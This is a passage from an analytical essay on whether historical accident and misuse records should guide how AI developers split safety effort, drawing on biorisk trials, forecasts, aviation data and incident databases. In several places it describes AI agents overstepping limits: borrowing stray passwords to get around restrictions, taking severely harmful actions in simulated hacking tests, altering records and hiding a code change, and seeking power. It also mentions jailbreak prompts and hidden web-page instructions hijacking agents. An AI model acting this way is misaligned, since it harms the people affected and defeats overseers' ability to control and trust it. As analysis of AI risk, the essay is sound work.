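The definition also covers systems that don't resemble opponents. Shah and colleagues count loan software that is biased against minority groups as misaligned, because the bias is in the model. If all 219 incidents in the AI Incident Database involving discrimination or toxic content were unintentional and counted as misalignment, only 341 of the database's 560 accidents would remain, and the ratio of accidents to intentional harms would fall from 1.3 to 0.8. An AI developer that assigned 100 safety staff in proportion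 to these incidents would go from 57 on accidents and 43 on misuse to 35 on mistakes, 22 on misalignment and 43 on misuse.

Other schemes classify these harms differently. *The AI risk repository* (2024) records whether a harm was intentional separately from whether a human or an AI caused it, so it can list an AI as an intentional cause. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) separates attacks from unintentional failures because threat modelling and quality assurance are different disciplines. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a scheme that groups accidents with malicious misuse and puts misaligned goals in a separate category.

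The table applies several of these schemes to the sales report.

| Scheme | What decides the category | Classification of the sales report |
|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Whether poor design caused the harm | Accident |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | The incentives as well as the last step | Accident, with structural causes if competition weakened the safeguards |
| Krueger | Whether people ignored an obvious risk | Structural, if the developer did so under competition |
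| Bensinger and Byrnes | What the developer intended | Accident |
| Shah and colleagues | Who the adversary is | Misalignment if the agent knew of the restriction, otherwise a mistake |
| *The AI risk repository* | Who acted, and whether the harm was intentional | Caused by AI, with intent open to dispute |
| *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* | Whether anyone attacked | Reliability failure |

The label can affect who works on the problem. A reliability team might check whether the agent's sales figures were correct, while a security team would be more likely to look for stray passwords.

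### Why accident records reveal little about misalignment

The laboratory and chemical records contain no cases of misaligned AI, but they put no useful limit on how often misalignment will happen, because the laboratories and plants in them had almost no machines that could plan a way around a safeguard. The absence of thefts from American laboratories is stronger evidence, because those laboratories held dangerous germs that somebody could have stolen. Three years without a theft therefore put an upper limit on the theft rate.

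Safeguards also work differently against a system that plans. Suppose there are 1,000 ways around a restriction and engineers have blocked 900 of them. A system that fails at random will hit an open route in one failure out of ten. Blocking another 99 routes cuts this to one in 1,000. But a system that keeps trying until something works will eventually find the last open route, so the extra blocks may only delay it.

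Some safety researchers think ordinary accidents aren't random either. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticises the older "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when holes in several layers of protection line up by chance. In newer safety science, researchers look for risk in the structure of the whole system. This makes accidents more like misalignment than the Swiss cheese model suggests, but a badly designed plant doesn't search for its own weak points, as a misaligned AI might.

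How far a misaligned system would act like an opponent is uncertain. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, examine the argument that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a highly capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to take power from people. They consider two objections:

1. Extreme power may be little better than moderate power for achieving most goals, and seizing it has costs. They reply that some goals, such as maximising pleasure, have no natural stopping point. A capable system could also seek power alongside more direct methods.
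2. A future system may follow a collection of habits instead of one consistent goal. They reply that such a system could probably still plan, and that training favours useful habits, which may include seeking power.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the argument is credible but not yet established. Counts of needle pricks and gas leaks don't help settle it, because neither the argument nor the objections depend on how often they happen.

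Records of human rule-breaking are a closer comparison for misaligned AI than accident records, because people also plan. An agent that borrows a password to finish a report is more like the employees in Verizon's data who abused their access for convenience than like an equipment failure. But the rate for employees can't be applied to AI agents, because agents don't risk losing a job or going to prison.

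Accident history may be more informative about the companies that build AI than about the AI itself. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares AI developers with the organisations behind the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, the Three Mile Island accident and the 737 MAX crashes. It argues that AI developers face the same pressures to drift towards failure, however capable their systems become. If this is right, past accidents can help predict how often a company will leave a password in an old file, but not what an agent will do when it finds one. The comparison also can't show how often this drift ends in disaster, because it leaves out organisations that drifted without one.

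### Are most AI failures ordinary errors?

Even if accident records reveal little about misalignment, they could still be a good guide to AI safety if most AI failures are ordinary errors. The best experimental support for this view comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), who asked in *The Hot Mess of AI* whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving unpredictably.

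Suppose a model answers the same question 100 times. If it gives the same wrong answer every time, its error is all *bias*, as we would expect from a system pursuing the wrong goal. If its answers vary, some of the error is *variance*, which Hägele and colleagues compare to the cause of an industrial accident. They divide the total as follows:

error = bias² + variance

The share that comes from variance is the model's *error-incoherence*. It runs from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when none is.

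Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, coding and AI safety questions. They usually ran each task at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. This was also true when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task, so task difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and, less clearly, more varied errors on the hardest ones.

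Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. But their tasks had clear right answers, and they worry that bias would dominate if training rewarded the wrong thing, as with an agent trained only to finish sales reports.

Their measure can also make planned behaviour look random if it is rare. Suppose an agent breaks into a database in a fraction p of its runs, with each break-in scored as 1 and each safe run as 0. Under the squared-error method that Hägele and colleagues use for coding, the total error is p, the squared bias is p², and the variance is p − p². Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, which is 1 − p. An agent that breaks in once in 100 runs would therefore have an error-incoherence of 0.99, however carefully it planned that break-in.

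In a simulated hacking exercise that Anthropic based on its earlier incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The formula would give an error-incoherence of 0.2 for Mythos 5 and 0.7 for the newer models. The newer models' failures would therefore seem less like misalignment and more like industrial accidents, even if the models planned the harmful runs in the same way as Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about how well these simulated results predict real-world behaviour.

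There is better evidence that today's models lack long-term goals of their own. In the real break-ins, Anthropic found no sign of aims beyond the assigned task or of attempts to evade oversight. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they had not yet seen training produce unintended long-term goals. But a model doesn't need a long-term goal to work around a safeguard, and Anthropic has since published case studies of agents altering records and hiding a code change.

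Accident data can help with ordinary errors, such as faulty voice recognition or a miscalculated benefit, but shouldn't be used to set the budget for misalignment. A developer that divided 100 safety staff using the ratio from Manheim and Lewis's list of pathogen exposures would assign 92 to accidents. The ratio doesn't show how many of those 92 should work on misalignment, which matters because misalignment and ordinary errors need different remedies. Shah and colleagues expect that making AI more capable will prevent many mistakes, but a more capable misaligned agent may also be better at finding passwords.

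Work on misalignment can also make misuse easier. An agent that does exactly what its user wants will steal a password if a thief asks it to, even though it wouldn't do so on its own initiative. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse for this reason. They think some approaches could avoid the trade-off, and they favour stronger governance and controls that limit what an AI system can do. A developer that moved staff to misalignment because accidents were more common in the past might therefore need more staff on misuse as well.

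## Does what AI can do break the historical pattern?

AI breaks the historical pattern if it multiplies accidents and misuse by different factors:

new ratio = old ratio × (growth in accidents ÷ growth in misuse)

People who think AI breaks with history usually point to four differences. AI could give attackers skills they lack, and defenders can use it too. Identical copies of an AI share the same flaws, and AI agents act faster than people can check them. More skilled attackers would lower the ratio, while better defence against them would raise it. Shared flaws and speed can make both accidents and attacks worse, so their effect on the ratio is harder to predict.

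### Intent and ability

A simple model of misuse multiplies the number of people who want to cause harm by the share of them who can:

attacks per year = people with intent × share who are able

Suppose 1,000 people a year would carry out a particular biological attack if they could. Skill follows a bell curve, and the attack takes skill three standard deviations above the average, which only 0.135% of people have. That gives 1.35 attacks a year. Laboratories that work with the same germ have 15 accidents a year. AI then raises everyone's skill by the same amount. The laboratory staff were already competent, so the number of accidents doesn't change.

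| Rise in skill | Share able to attack | Attacks per year | Accidents per year | Accidents per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.135% | 1.35 | 15 | 11 |
| Half a standard deviation | 0.62% | 6.2 | 15 | 2.4 |
| One standard deviation | 2.3% | 23 | 15 | 0.7 |

Half a standard deviation is a modest gain, equal to 7.5 points on an IQ test. It still makes attacks 4.6 times as common, because for every person who has the required skill, more than three fall just short of it. If half of all people could already carry out an attack, the same gain would raise the share only to 69%. AI should therefore change the ratio most for attacks that almost nobody can manage today.

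The model assumes that people who want to do harm are as skilled as everyone else, but they may be less skilled, or they may prefer bombs to germs however much help they get. It also assumes that AI doesn't lead to more accidents. But AI that teaches laboratory work would also help hobbyists and small companies, and some of them would have accidents. If accidents also became 4.6 times as common, the ratio would stay at 11. Such a large increase seems unlikely for dangerous germs, because people with a legitimate reason to handle them can usually get training without AI, while attackers can't easily get expert advice elsewhere.

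Because experts are already skilled, AI may increase the severity of their attacks more than the number of attackers. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the research organisation GovAI, describes AI agents that can run some specialised biology software by themselves. These agents let more people use the software and let experts test far more designs than before. The forum post *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses* argues that researchers should worry about experts first, since they need the least help to become dangerous.

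### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%. That rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of solving laboratory problems. The generalists gave similar answers.

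The experts also forecast the risk if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. Their median forecast was 1.25%, or 0.4% with two safeguards in place. Developers would keep their most advanced models closed and protect them against tricks that get around safety rules, and companies that sell synthetic DNA would check their customers and orders. By this estimate, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

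These forecasts are hard to reconcile. An AI that does well on a test sounds less dangerous than one that has enabled half of non-experts to make a virus, yet the experts assigned a higher risk to the test result. Most of them expected AI to reach that test score after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' forecast for 2028 should then have become 1.5%.

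A later survey did not find such a jump. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a similar outbreak in 2028, and the median answer was again 0.3%. Their definition was slightly broader because it included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The two surveys had different respondents, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that forecasters find a high test score less alarming once it has been achieved.

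They also disagreed widely. A quarter of the 77 put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. Mengesha and colleagues would decline to give an estimate if experts' plausible range were that wide.

We can't tell the ratio of accidents to attacks from either a rise to 1.5% or a steady 0.3%, because Parry and colleagues count both laboratory leaks and attacks as "human-caused" outbreaks. Suppose the 0.3% is half accidents and half attacks, in line with the American government's assessment of virus research. If the whole increase to 1.5% came from attacks, attacks would become nine times as likely as accidents, but if both grew at the same rate, they would stay equally likely.

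### Trials with novices

Controlled trials, a recent development, can measure how much AI raises people's ability, but not how many people want to do harm. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) found that the existing studies were often speculative or had weak methods.

The largest laboratory trial is Hong, Kleinman and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). For eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that modelled the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

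Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it. AI users succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further before they gave up or ran out of time. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

If attacks in the invented example grew by the same factor, they would rise to 1.9 a year and the ratio would fall from 11 to about 8. At the top of the range, it would fall to about 4. So even the largest rise in ability consistent with this trial would shift the balance towards misuse without reversing it.

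Despite its size, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because so few people finished the core tasks. It also left out obtaining materials, equipping a laboratory and joining the steps together, all of which a real attacker would have to do. AI might help less with some of these, which would make the gain in completed attacks smaller than the gain in laboratory tasks.

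Results on computer-based tests are very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. They still did worse than the AI models did alone, so some of them must have ignored good answers or asked poor questions.

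AI also seems to help people who are already trained. In 2026, Anthropic tested 33 biologists with doctorates and scored their written plans for a dangerous biological scenario. The average score was 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, but Anthropic's graders judged none of the plans fully workable.

### Can text replace practice?

Many people read the laboratory trial as proof that the need for practical skill, or *tacit knowledge*, protects the public. Laboratory work, like cooking, is hard to learn from written instructions alone because it takes steady hands and the ability to notice when something is going wrong. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this view, since watching someone do a task may teach more than reading about it.

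*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the trial using participants' notebooks and their conversations with AI, and suggests that clumsy laboratory work was not the only obstacle. In one task, Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 AI users as requesting the right materials, but only 12 succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked, and AI models had often given the participants wrong advice.

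Twelve of the 29 people on the right track (41%) succeeded. At that rate, about 25 of the 60 people who requested materials would have finished the task if all of them had been on the right track, about twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, because people who avoid bad advice may also be better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what novices could do now.

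Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn basic techniques within weeks, even without a teacher, but diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years of experience. Jia and colleagues, who work at SecureBio, think the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills.

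Their argument weakens the case that AI will multiply attacks. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022 alone. If basic skills were enough, many people could already carry out an attack, and the small number of attacks would mean that very few of them want to. AI would then add little, as in the invented example when half of all people are already able. AI matters most if the necessary skills are rare now but a model can teach them or make them unnecessary.

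Automation could make some practical laboratory skills unnecessary. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. The person making the request needs less practical skill, but people still built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and dealt with several breakdowns. The demonstrations used only DNA and similar molecules, with no living cells, and Turner notes that they don't show that a novice could do dangerous work there.

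The trial's results also changed forecasts only slightly. Before seeing them, the median respondent in Parry and colleagues' survey expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The actual figure was 5.2%. After learning this, the respondents who took a second survey lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what the risk would be if a repeat of the trial found larger effects. The median forecast was 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. By that forecast, a fivefold increase in novices' success rate would only slightly more than double the risk, whereas the simple model implies five times as many attacks.

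The two can agree if novices account for only part of the risk. Call their share of the original 0.3% f, and suppose that only their part grows. Then:

0.3% × (1 + 4f) = 0.7%, so f = 1/3

If half of novices succeeded, a tenfold increase in their success rate, the same share would imply a risk of 1.2%, close to the forecasters' median of 1.3%. The forecasters didn't break the risk down by source, but their answers are consistent with two-thirds of the original risk coming from sources that novice skill doesn't affect, such as professional laboratories, governments and trained attackers.

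### One flaw in every copy

When a worker in one laboratory pricks a finger, workers elsewhere are no more likely to do the same, but copies of an AI model all share the same flaws.

Suppose a million customers use the same model, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure each year. If the failures are independent, about 1,000 customers have one every year. If the failures all come from a single flaw that affects either everyone or no one, there are none in 999 years out of 1,000 and a million in the remaining year. The expected number is 1,000 a year in both cases. But with the shared flaw, there is a 99% chance that ten years of records would contain no failures, and a planner who relied on those records would leave accidents out of the budget.

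Real systems fall between these extremes, because customers ask a model different things and connect it to different tools. The CrowdStrike outage shows how far a shared software flaw can spread. Researchers expect similar failures among AI agents built on the same model, and errors could also pass from one agent to another, but there is little evidence about either from systems in everyday use.

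Shared flaws help attackers too. A prompt that gets around the safety rules in one copy of a model will usually work on the others, and instructions hidden on a popular web page could hijack many agents that read it. Attackers can also find flaws that ordinary users almost never run into. If one input in a billion makes a model fail, a service that receives a billion inputs a day will have about one accidental failure a day, but an attacker who discovers that input can send it thousands of times.

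Repairs prevent accidents more than they prevent attacks. A company that runs a model on its own computers can fix every customer's copy with one update, but it can't fix copies that people have downloaded. Honest users will generally want the repaired version, while an attacker can keep the old one for as long as it works. A flaw shared by all copies may therefore cause more accidents than attacks when it first appears, and the reverse a year later.

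### Agents that outpace their supervisors

The harm that a faulty process does before someone stops it depends on its speed and on how long people take to notice:

harm = harmful actions per minute × minutes until someone stops it

Speed alone multiplies accidental and deliberate harm equally. If a supervisor takes an hour to notice a problem, a clerk who makes one wrong payment a minute will have made 60, while an AI agent that makes 100 a minute will have made 6,000. A thief's agent could take money from customers at the same rate.

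Speed also allows more attacks, since hackers no longer have to do each step by hand. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models for 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people making only the main decisions. At the time, agents often lost track of long attacks or failed to recover from simple errors. In 2026, agents broke into outside companies' systems during developers' own tests, so these failures are now less of an obstacle.

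Attackers can use AI agents before the agents are reliable enough for honest users. An agent that fails at nine tasks out of ten is useless to a hospital, but a criminal can use it to target 1,000 companies and rob 100 of them. This would raise the ratio of misuse to accidents while agents are still unreliable. As agents improve, hospitals and banks will hand over more work to them, which will create more opportunities for accidents even if each task becomes safer.

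Companies also have more control over their own agents than over an attacker's. A bank can cap the number of payments an agent makes in an hour or require a person to approve large ones. These limits slow the work, so a bank under pressure from competitors may loosen them, but an attacker has no reason to adopt them.

### AI for defence

An AI system found 77% of the flaws that organisers had planted in real software for a contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Attackers and defenders can both use this skill, so its effect depends on who uses it first and what they do next.

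Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and a defender's AI finds 77 of them. An attacker with the same AI would probably find the same 77. The attacker gains nothing if the defender has fixed them all, but if customers have installed only a quarter of the fixes, about 58 of those flaws are still open. Faster discovery therefore makes slow patching more dangerous, although the fixes still reduce both accidents and attacks.

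Other defences act mainly on misuse. In the biology forecasts, checks on DNA orders and protections against jailbreaking closed models nearly cancelled the added risk. But a survey of 375 specialised biology tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. In another study, 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and about three-fifths of those were fully open source, so anyone could download them and remove any safeguards.

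In Google DeepMind's safety plan, Shah and colleagues propose a broader defence, which is to use AI to strengthen society's protections so that severe harm stays difficult even for someone with AI help. In the intent-and-ability model, this raises the skill an attack requires. If AI raises everyone's skill by half a standard deviation and better defences raise the requirement by the same amount, the share of people able to carry out an attack returns to 0.135% and the historical ratio holds.

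### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case that AI will follow the pattern of older technologies. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a technology can be both normal and important. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but expect people and organisations to limit the pace of change more than the models' abilities will.

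According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, safety has made commercial sense in aviation and self-driving cars, where it is clear who caused a crash and the law makes them pay, but less so in social media, where harm is harder to trace. AI could resemble either group. If a medical chatbot's maker has to pay for bad advice, accidents should become rarer, as they did in aviation, and the ratio of accidents to misuse would fall even if misuse stayed constant.

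Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences against misuse to be outside the model, at the point where someone tries to use it for harm. A model that writes an email can't easily detect whether the email is part of a fraud, but a mail service can look for signs of one. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they call attempts to keep AI out of the wrong hands "brittle" because such attempts depend on a single barrier. They would rather spread defences across society.

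Their view doesn't necessarily imply a stable ratio of accidents to misuse. Hospitals, banks and governments adopt new tools slowly because they have to rewrite procedures, train staff and satisfy regulators. Scammers don't have to do any of this. If slow adoption by organisations is the main limit on AI's effects, it will hold back accidents more than fraud, and the ratio will shift towards misuse for some years. The growing share of deliberate harm in the AI Incident Database fits this pattern, although changes in press coverage could also explain it.

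Practical obstacles slow biological attackers more, because they need equipment, materials and a way to release a germ. Many of these obstacles lie outside the AI model, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would suggest. Automated laboratories could remove some of them, but AutoDNA still depended on an institution that could build and staff it.

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan defends the theory as correct unless there is a sharp break, for example because AI systems begin to improve themselves. Such a break could raise attackers' abilities faster than companies and regulators could respond, and past ratios would then lose most of their value as a guide.

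### Predictions that failed

Warnings about mass bioterrorism have a poor record. In 2008 a commission created by the US Congress warned in *World at Risk* that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction by the end of 2013 unless the world acted decisively. It thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. Terrorists carried out no mass-casualty biological attack in those years.

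In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker that bioterrorism or a biological error would cause a million casualties in a single event by the end of 2020. COVID-19 harmed far more than a million people, but it supports Rees's prediction only if the virus came from human activity such as laboratory work, and even then it would probably count as an accident rather than misuse.

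These failures are a reason to doubt anyone who is confident that an attack is coming, but they are weaker evidence that attacks will stay rare. A forecast of slightly more than 50% should fail almost half the time, and the commission had also made its warning conditional on what governments did. More importantly, the record of attacks since 2008 comes from a period when AI could not help with laboratory work, so we can't tell from it how many people would have attacked if the work had been easier.

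Forecasters have erred in both directions. The experts in the 2025 survey underestimated how soon AI would match top virologists on a test, while the respondents to the later survey overestimated how much AI would help beginners. Adjusting all forecasts in one direction would not correct both errors.

### Growth that leaves the ratio unchanged

Some of the increase in AI misuse comes from wider use of AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) predicted that misuse would grow with overall use, as it did with electricity and computer networks. More honest use also means more accidents, so this growth raises both sides of the ratio of accidents to misuse.

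The invented laboratory example shows how general growth differs from a change in attackers' skill. The table assumes that laboratory work and the number of people who intend harm both grow tenfold.

| Change | Accidents per year | Attacks per year | Accidents per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 1.35 | 11 |
| Ten times as much activity | 150 | 13.5 | 11 |
| Half a standard deviation more skill | 15 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
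| Both | 150 | 62 | 2.4 |
| Both, with defences that stop 90% of attacks | 150 | 6.2 | 24 |

Tenfold growth in activity multiplies the harm to prevent by ten but leaves the ratio at 11. The rise in skill adds far less harm but makes the historical ratio wrong by a factor of 4.6. Strong defences make the historical ratio wrong in the opposite direction, because attacks become rarer relative to accidents than they were before AI.

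## How should base rates enter spending decisions?

To set a budget, an AI developer that knew the true ratio of accidental to deliberate harm would still need to know the *marginal value* of each kind of work, meaning the harm that the next unit of money or effort would prevent. This value may be low for the larger source of harm if that harm is expensive to reduce or plenty of people are already working on it.

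### The next dollar

Suppose another $1 million would prevent five deaths if the developer spent it on accidents and ten if it spent it on misuse. Moving $1 million from accidents to misuse would then save about five more lives at no extra cost. The developer can keep gaining this way until the two marginal values are equal:

harm prevented by the next dollar on accidents = harm prevented by the next dollar on misuse

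The values usually converge as money moves, because people tend to take the cheapest and most effective precautions first.

In an invented example, accidents cause an expected 1,000 deaths a year and misuse causes 100. Companies have already taken the cheap precautions against accidents, so each extra $1 million prevents only 0.5% of the remaining accidental deaths. They have neglected misuse, where each extra $1 million prevents 10% of the remaining deaths. The first $1 million therefore prevents five deaths if it goes to accidents and ten if it goes to misuse. The second million on misuse prevents nine deaths and the third about eight. The eighth would prevent only 4.8, so it would prevent more deaths if it went to accidents.

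| Budget | Best split (accidents, misuse) | Deaths prevented | Ten-to-one split (accidents, misuse) | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $11 million | $4 million, $7 million | 72 | $10 million, $1 million | 59 |
| $22 million | $14 million, $8 million | 125 | $20 million, $2 million | 114 |
| $110 million | $98 million, $12 million | 460 | $100 million, $10 million | 459 |

If the developer has $11 million to spend, it should put most of the money into preventing misuse, even though accidents cause ten times as much harm. With $110 million, it runs out of cheap ways to prevent misuse, and splitting the money in proportion to harm is almost exactly right.

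A proportional split is always right under one condition, which is that each doubling of spending prevents the same share of the harm in both categories. The marginal value of spending is then c × H ÷ x, where H is the harm, x is the amount already spent and c measures how well the harm responds to spending. Setting the two marginal values equal gives:

spending ratio = harm ratio × (c for accidents ÷ c for misuse)

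If the two values of c are equal, spending should be proportional to harm, as people who argue from base rates assume. If misuse responds five times as well to spending, a harm ratio of ten to one implies a spending ratio of only two to one. The developer would then assign 67 of its 100 safety staff to accidents instead of 91.

A historical record can help estimate the harm ratio but contains little information about c. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie noted that the American government expected to spend almost $13 billion on health security that year. They knew of no quantitative assessment of how much this spending had reduced the chance of attacks or pandemics.

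### How much weight old data deserve

A developer that doubts whether old cases resemble AI can discount them without ignoring them. Take the 65 accidents and six deliberate events in Manheim and Lewis's list of pathogen exposures. Before looking at the list, the developer treats every possible share of misuse, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. Statisticians call this starting point Beta(1,1), and it has the same effect as having already seen one accident and one deliberate event. The developer then adds the events in the list, multiplying both counts by a weight w between 0 and 1:

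expected misuse share = (1 + 6w) ÷ (2 + 71w)

The last column of the table adds ten invented AI cases at full weight, four of them deliberate.

| Weight w | Events the old list is worth | Expected misuse share | Standard deviation | Share after ten new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 10% | 3 points | 13% |
| 0.1 | 7.1 | 18% | 12 points | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 39% | 25 points | 40% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 29 points | 42% |

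The 71 old events outweigh ten new cases if each old event gets full weight (w = 1), but not if each gets a weight of 0.1. The choice of w therefore matters most for harms that AI has rarely caused. For fraud and deepfakes, the hundreds of entries in the AI Incident Database would far outweigh the old events at any w.

The weight w should depend on how well old cases predict new ones. An analyst can sometimes test this by hiding the most recent years of a record, predicting them from the earlier years with several values of w, and keeping the value that predicts best. Verizon's breach data would probably support a low weight, because the mix of causes changes quickly. If no such test is possible, the developer has to judge whether the causes are still the same. Tired workers still prick their fingers much as they did in 1986, but a novice looking for help with a pathogen now has very different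 tools.

Another option is to discount each event by its age. Four of the six deliberate events in the list began before 1994, while many of the accidents date from the 2000s, so an age discount would shrink the misuse count faster than the accident count. This is the opposite of what is intended if the reason for discounting is that attacks are becoming easier.

Lowering w expresses only a general doubt about the record, so a developer that expects a particular change should adjust the ratio directly. If it thinks AI will make attacks 4.6 times as common without changing the number of accidents, six attacks become about 28, and the misuse share rises from 8% to 30%. Lowering w also doesn't correct for secret weapons tests or unreported needle pricks.

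The 50% share at a weight of zero comes from dividing harm into two categories and knowing nothing about either, so it is not a finding about AI. A developer that started with three categories (mistakes, misalignment and misuse) and treated them alike would expect a misuse share of one-third.

All these percentages are shares of events, not of harm, so the developer would still have to multiply each expected count by mean severity before using the marginal rule.

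### Low rates that depend on past spending

A record shows how often harm happened with the precautions of the time in place:

recorded rate = rate without precautions × share of harm that precautions fail to stop

If background checks stop 95% of thefts and one theft a decade still happens, there would be 20 a decade without the checks. The low rate can't justify removing the existing checks, though it may mean that *more* checks would achieve little. A manager who saw only the one theft might miss this and conclude that the checks were a waste of money.

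American laboratories that handle dangerous germs may be in this position, because the FBI checks everyone who applies for access. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval from the Federal Select Agent Program. Each approval lasts three years. The program granted 4,210 approvals that year and barred 18 people.

These figures and the absence of thefts don't show whether the checks prevented many thefts or none. The most common reason for barring someone, in seven of the 18 cases, was that they were in the country unlawfully, which is weak evidence that they planned to steal a pathogen. The checks may also deter some people from applying, and nobody can count them. But a records check does little to stop an insider with a clean record. Comparing thefts before and after a change in the rules would provide better evidence.

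### Deliberate crashes in aviation

The risk of death on a scheduled passenger flight fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement*. CBS News' *Accidental airplane deaths decline, but deliberate crashes go up* (2016) credits much of aviation's safety gains to better engineering, with designers applying lessons from crash investigations to each new generation of aircraft.

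As accidents became rarer, deliberate acts came to account for a larger share of deaths. CBS News reports a count by the aviation data company Flightglobal for two unusual years:

| Year | Accidental deaths | Deliberate deaths | Accidental deaths per deliberate death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 436 | 537 | 0.8 |
| 2015 | 161 | 374 | 0.4 |

In each year, two events account for all the deliberate deaths, so reclassifying one event could change that year's ratio substantially. One of the 2014 events was the disappearance of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 with 239 people aboard. Many experts suspect a deliberate act, but nobody has established the cause. If it was an accident, the 2014 ratio rises to 2.3.

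Figures for a whole decade are steadier. Insurance Journal reports that accidents killed 1,745 people on Western-built jets from 2012 to 2021. In that period, three crashes that pilots apparently caused on purpose, including Flight 370, killed 422. That is about four accidental deaths for each death in a pilot murder-suicide, not counting terrorism or missile attacks.

Deliberate crashes can cause a larger share of deaths without becoming more common. From 2001 to 2010, 5,005 people died on Western-built jets. If accidents had killed that many in the later period, the 422 deliberate deaths would have been 8% of the total. Accidents killed far fewer, so the deliberate share was 19%. A regulator who saw only the percentages might think that pilots had become more dangerous.

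A larger share doesn't make deliberate crashes cheap to prevent, either. In autumn 2026, a flydubai co-pilot attacked the captain with an axe in an alleged attempt to crash the plane. *Airline chiefs say can't fully guard against rogue pilots after flydubai attack* (Payne and Plucinska, 2026) reports that airline executives acknowledged afterwards that it was hard to guard against a rogue pilot. In 2015, a panel advising the American aviation regulator found "no convincing evidence" that screening for suicidal tendencies would prevent such crashes, according to Insurance Journal. European regulators recommended keeping two people in the cockpit at all times. This may help, but a China Eastern jet that crashed in 2022, possibly on purpose, reportedly had three pilots there.

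Some precautions against one attacker help another. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American airlines had to fit reinforced cockpit doors by April 2003 (Lo Nostro, 2026, *Key aircraft incidents that reshaped aviation safety rules since 9/11*). In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew into a French mountainside with 150 people aboard. French authorities still advised against changing the doors, because a change could undermine security against hijackers. The marginal value of a stronger door is therefore the harm it prevents minus the harm it makes easier.

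### Counting events that have never happened

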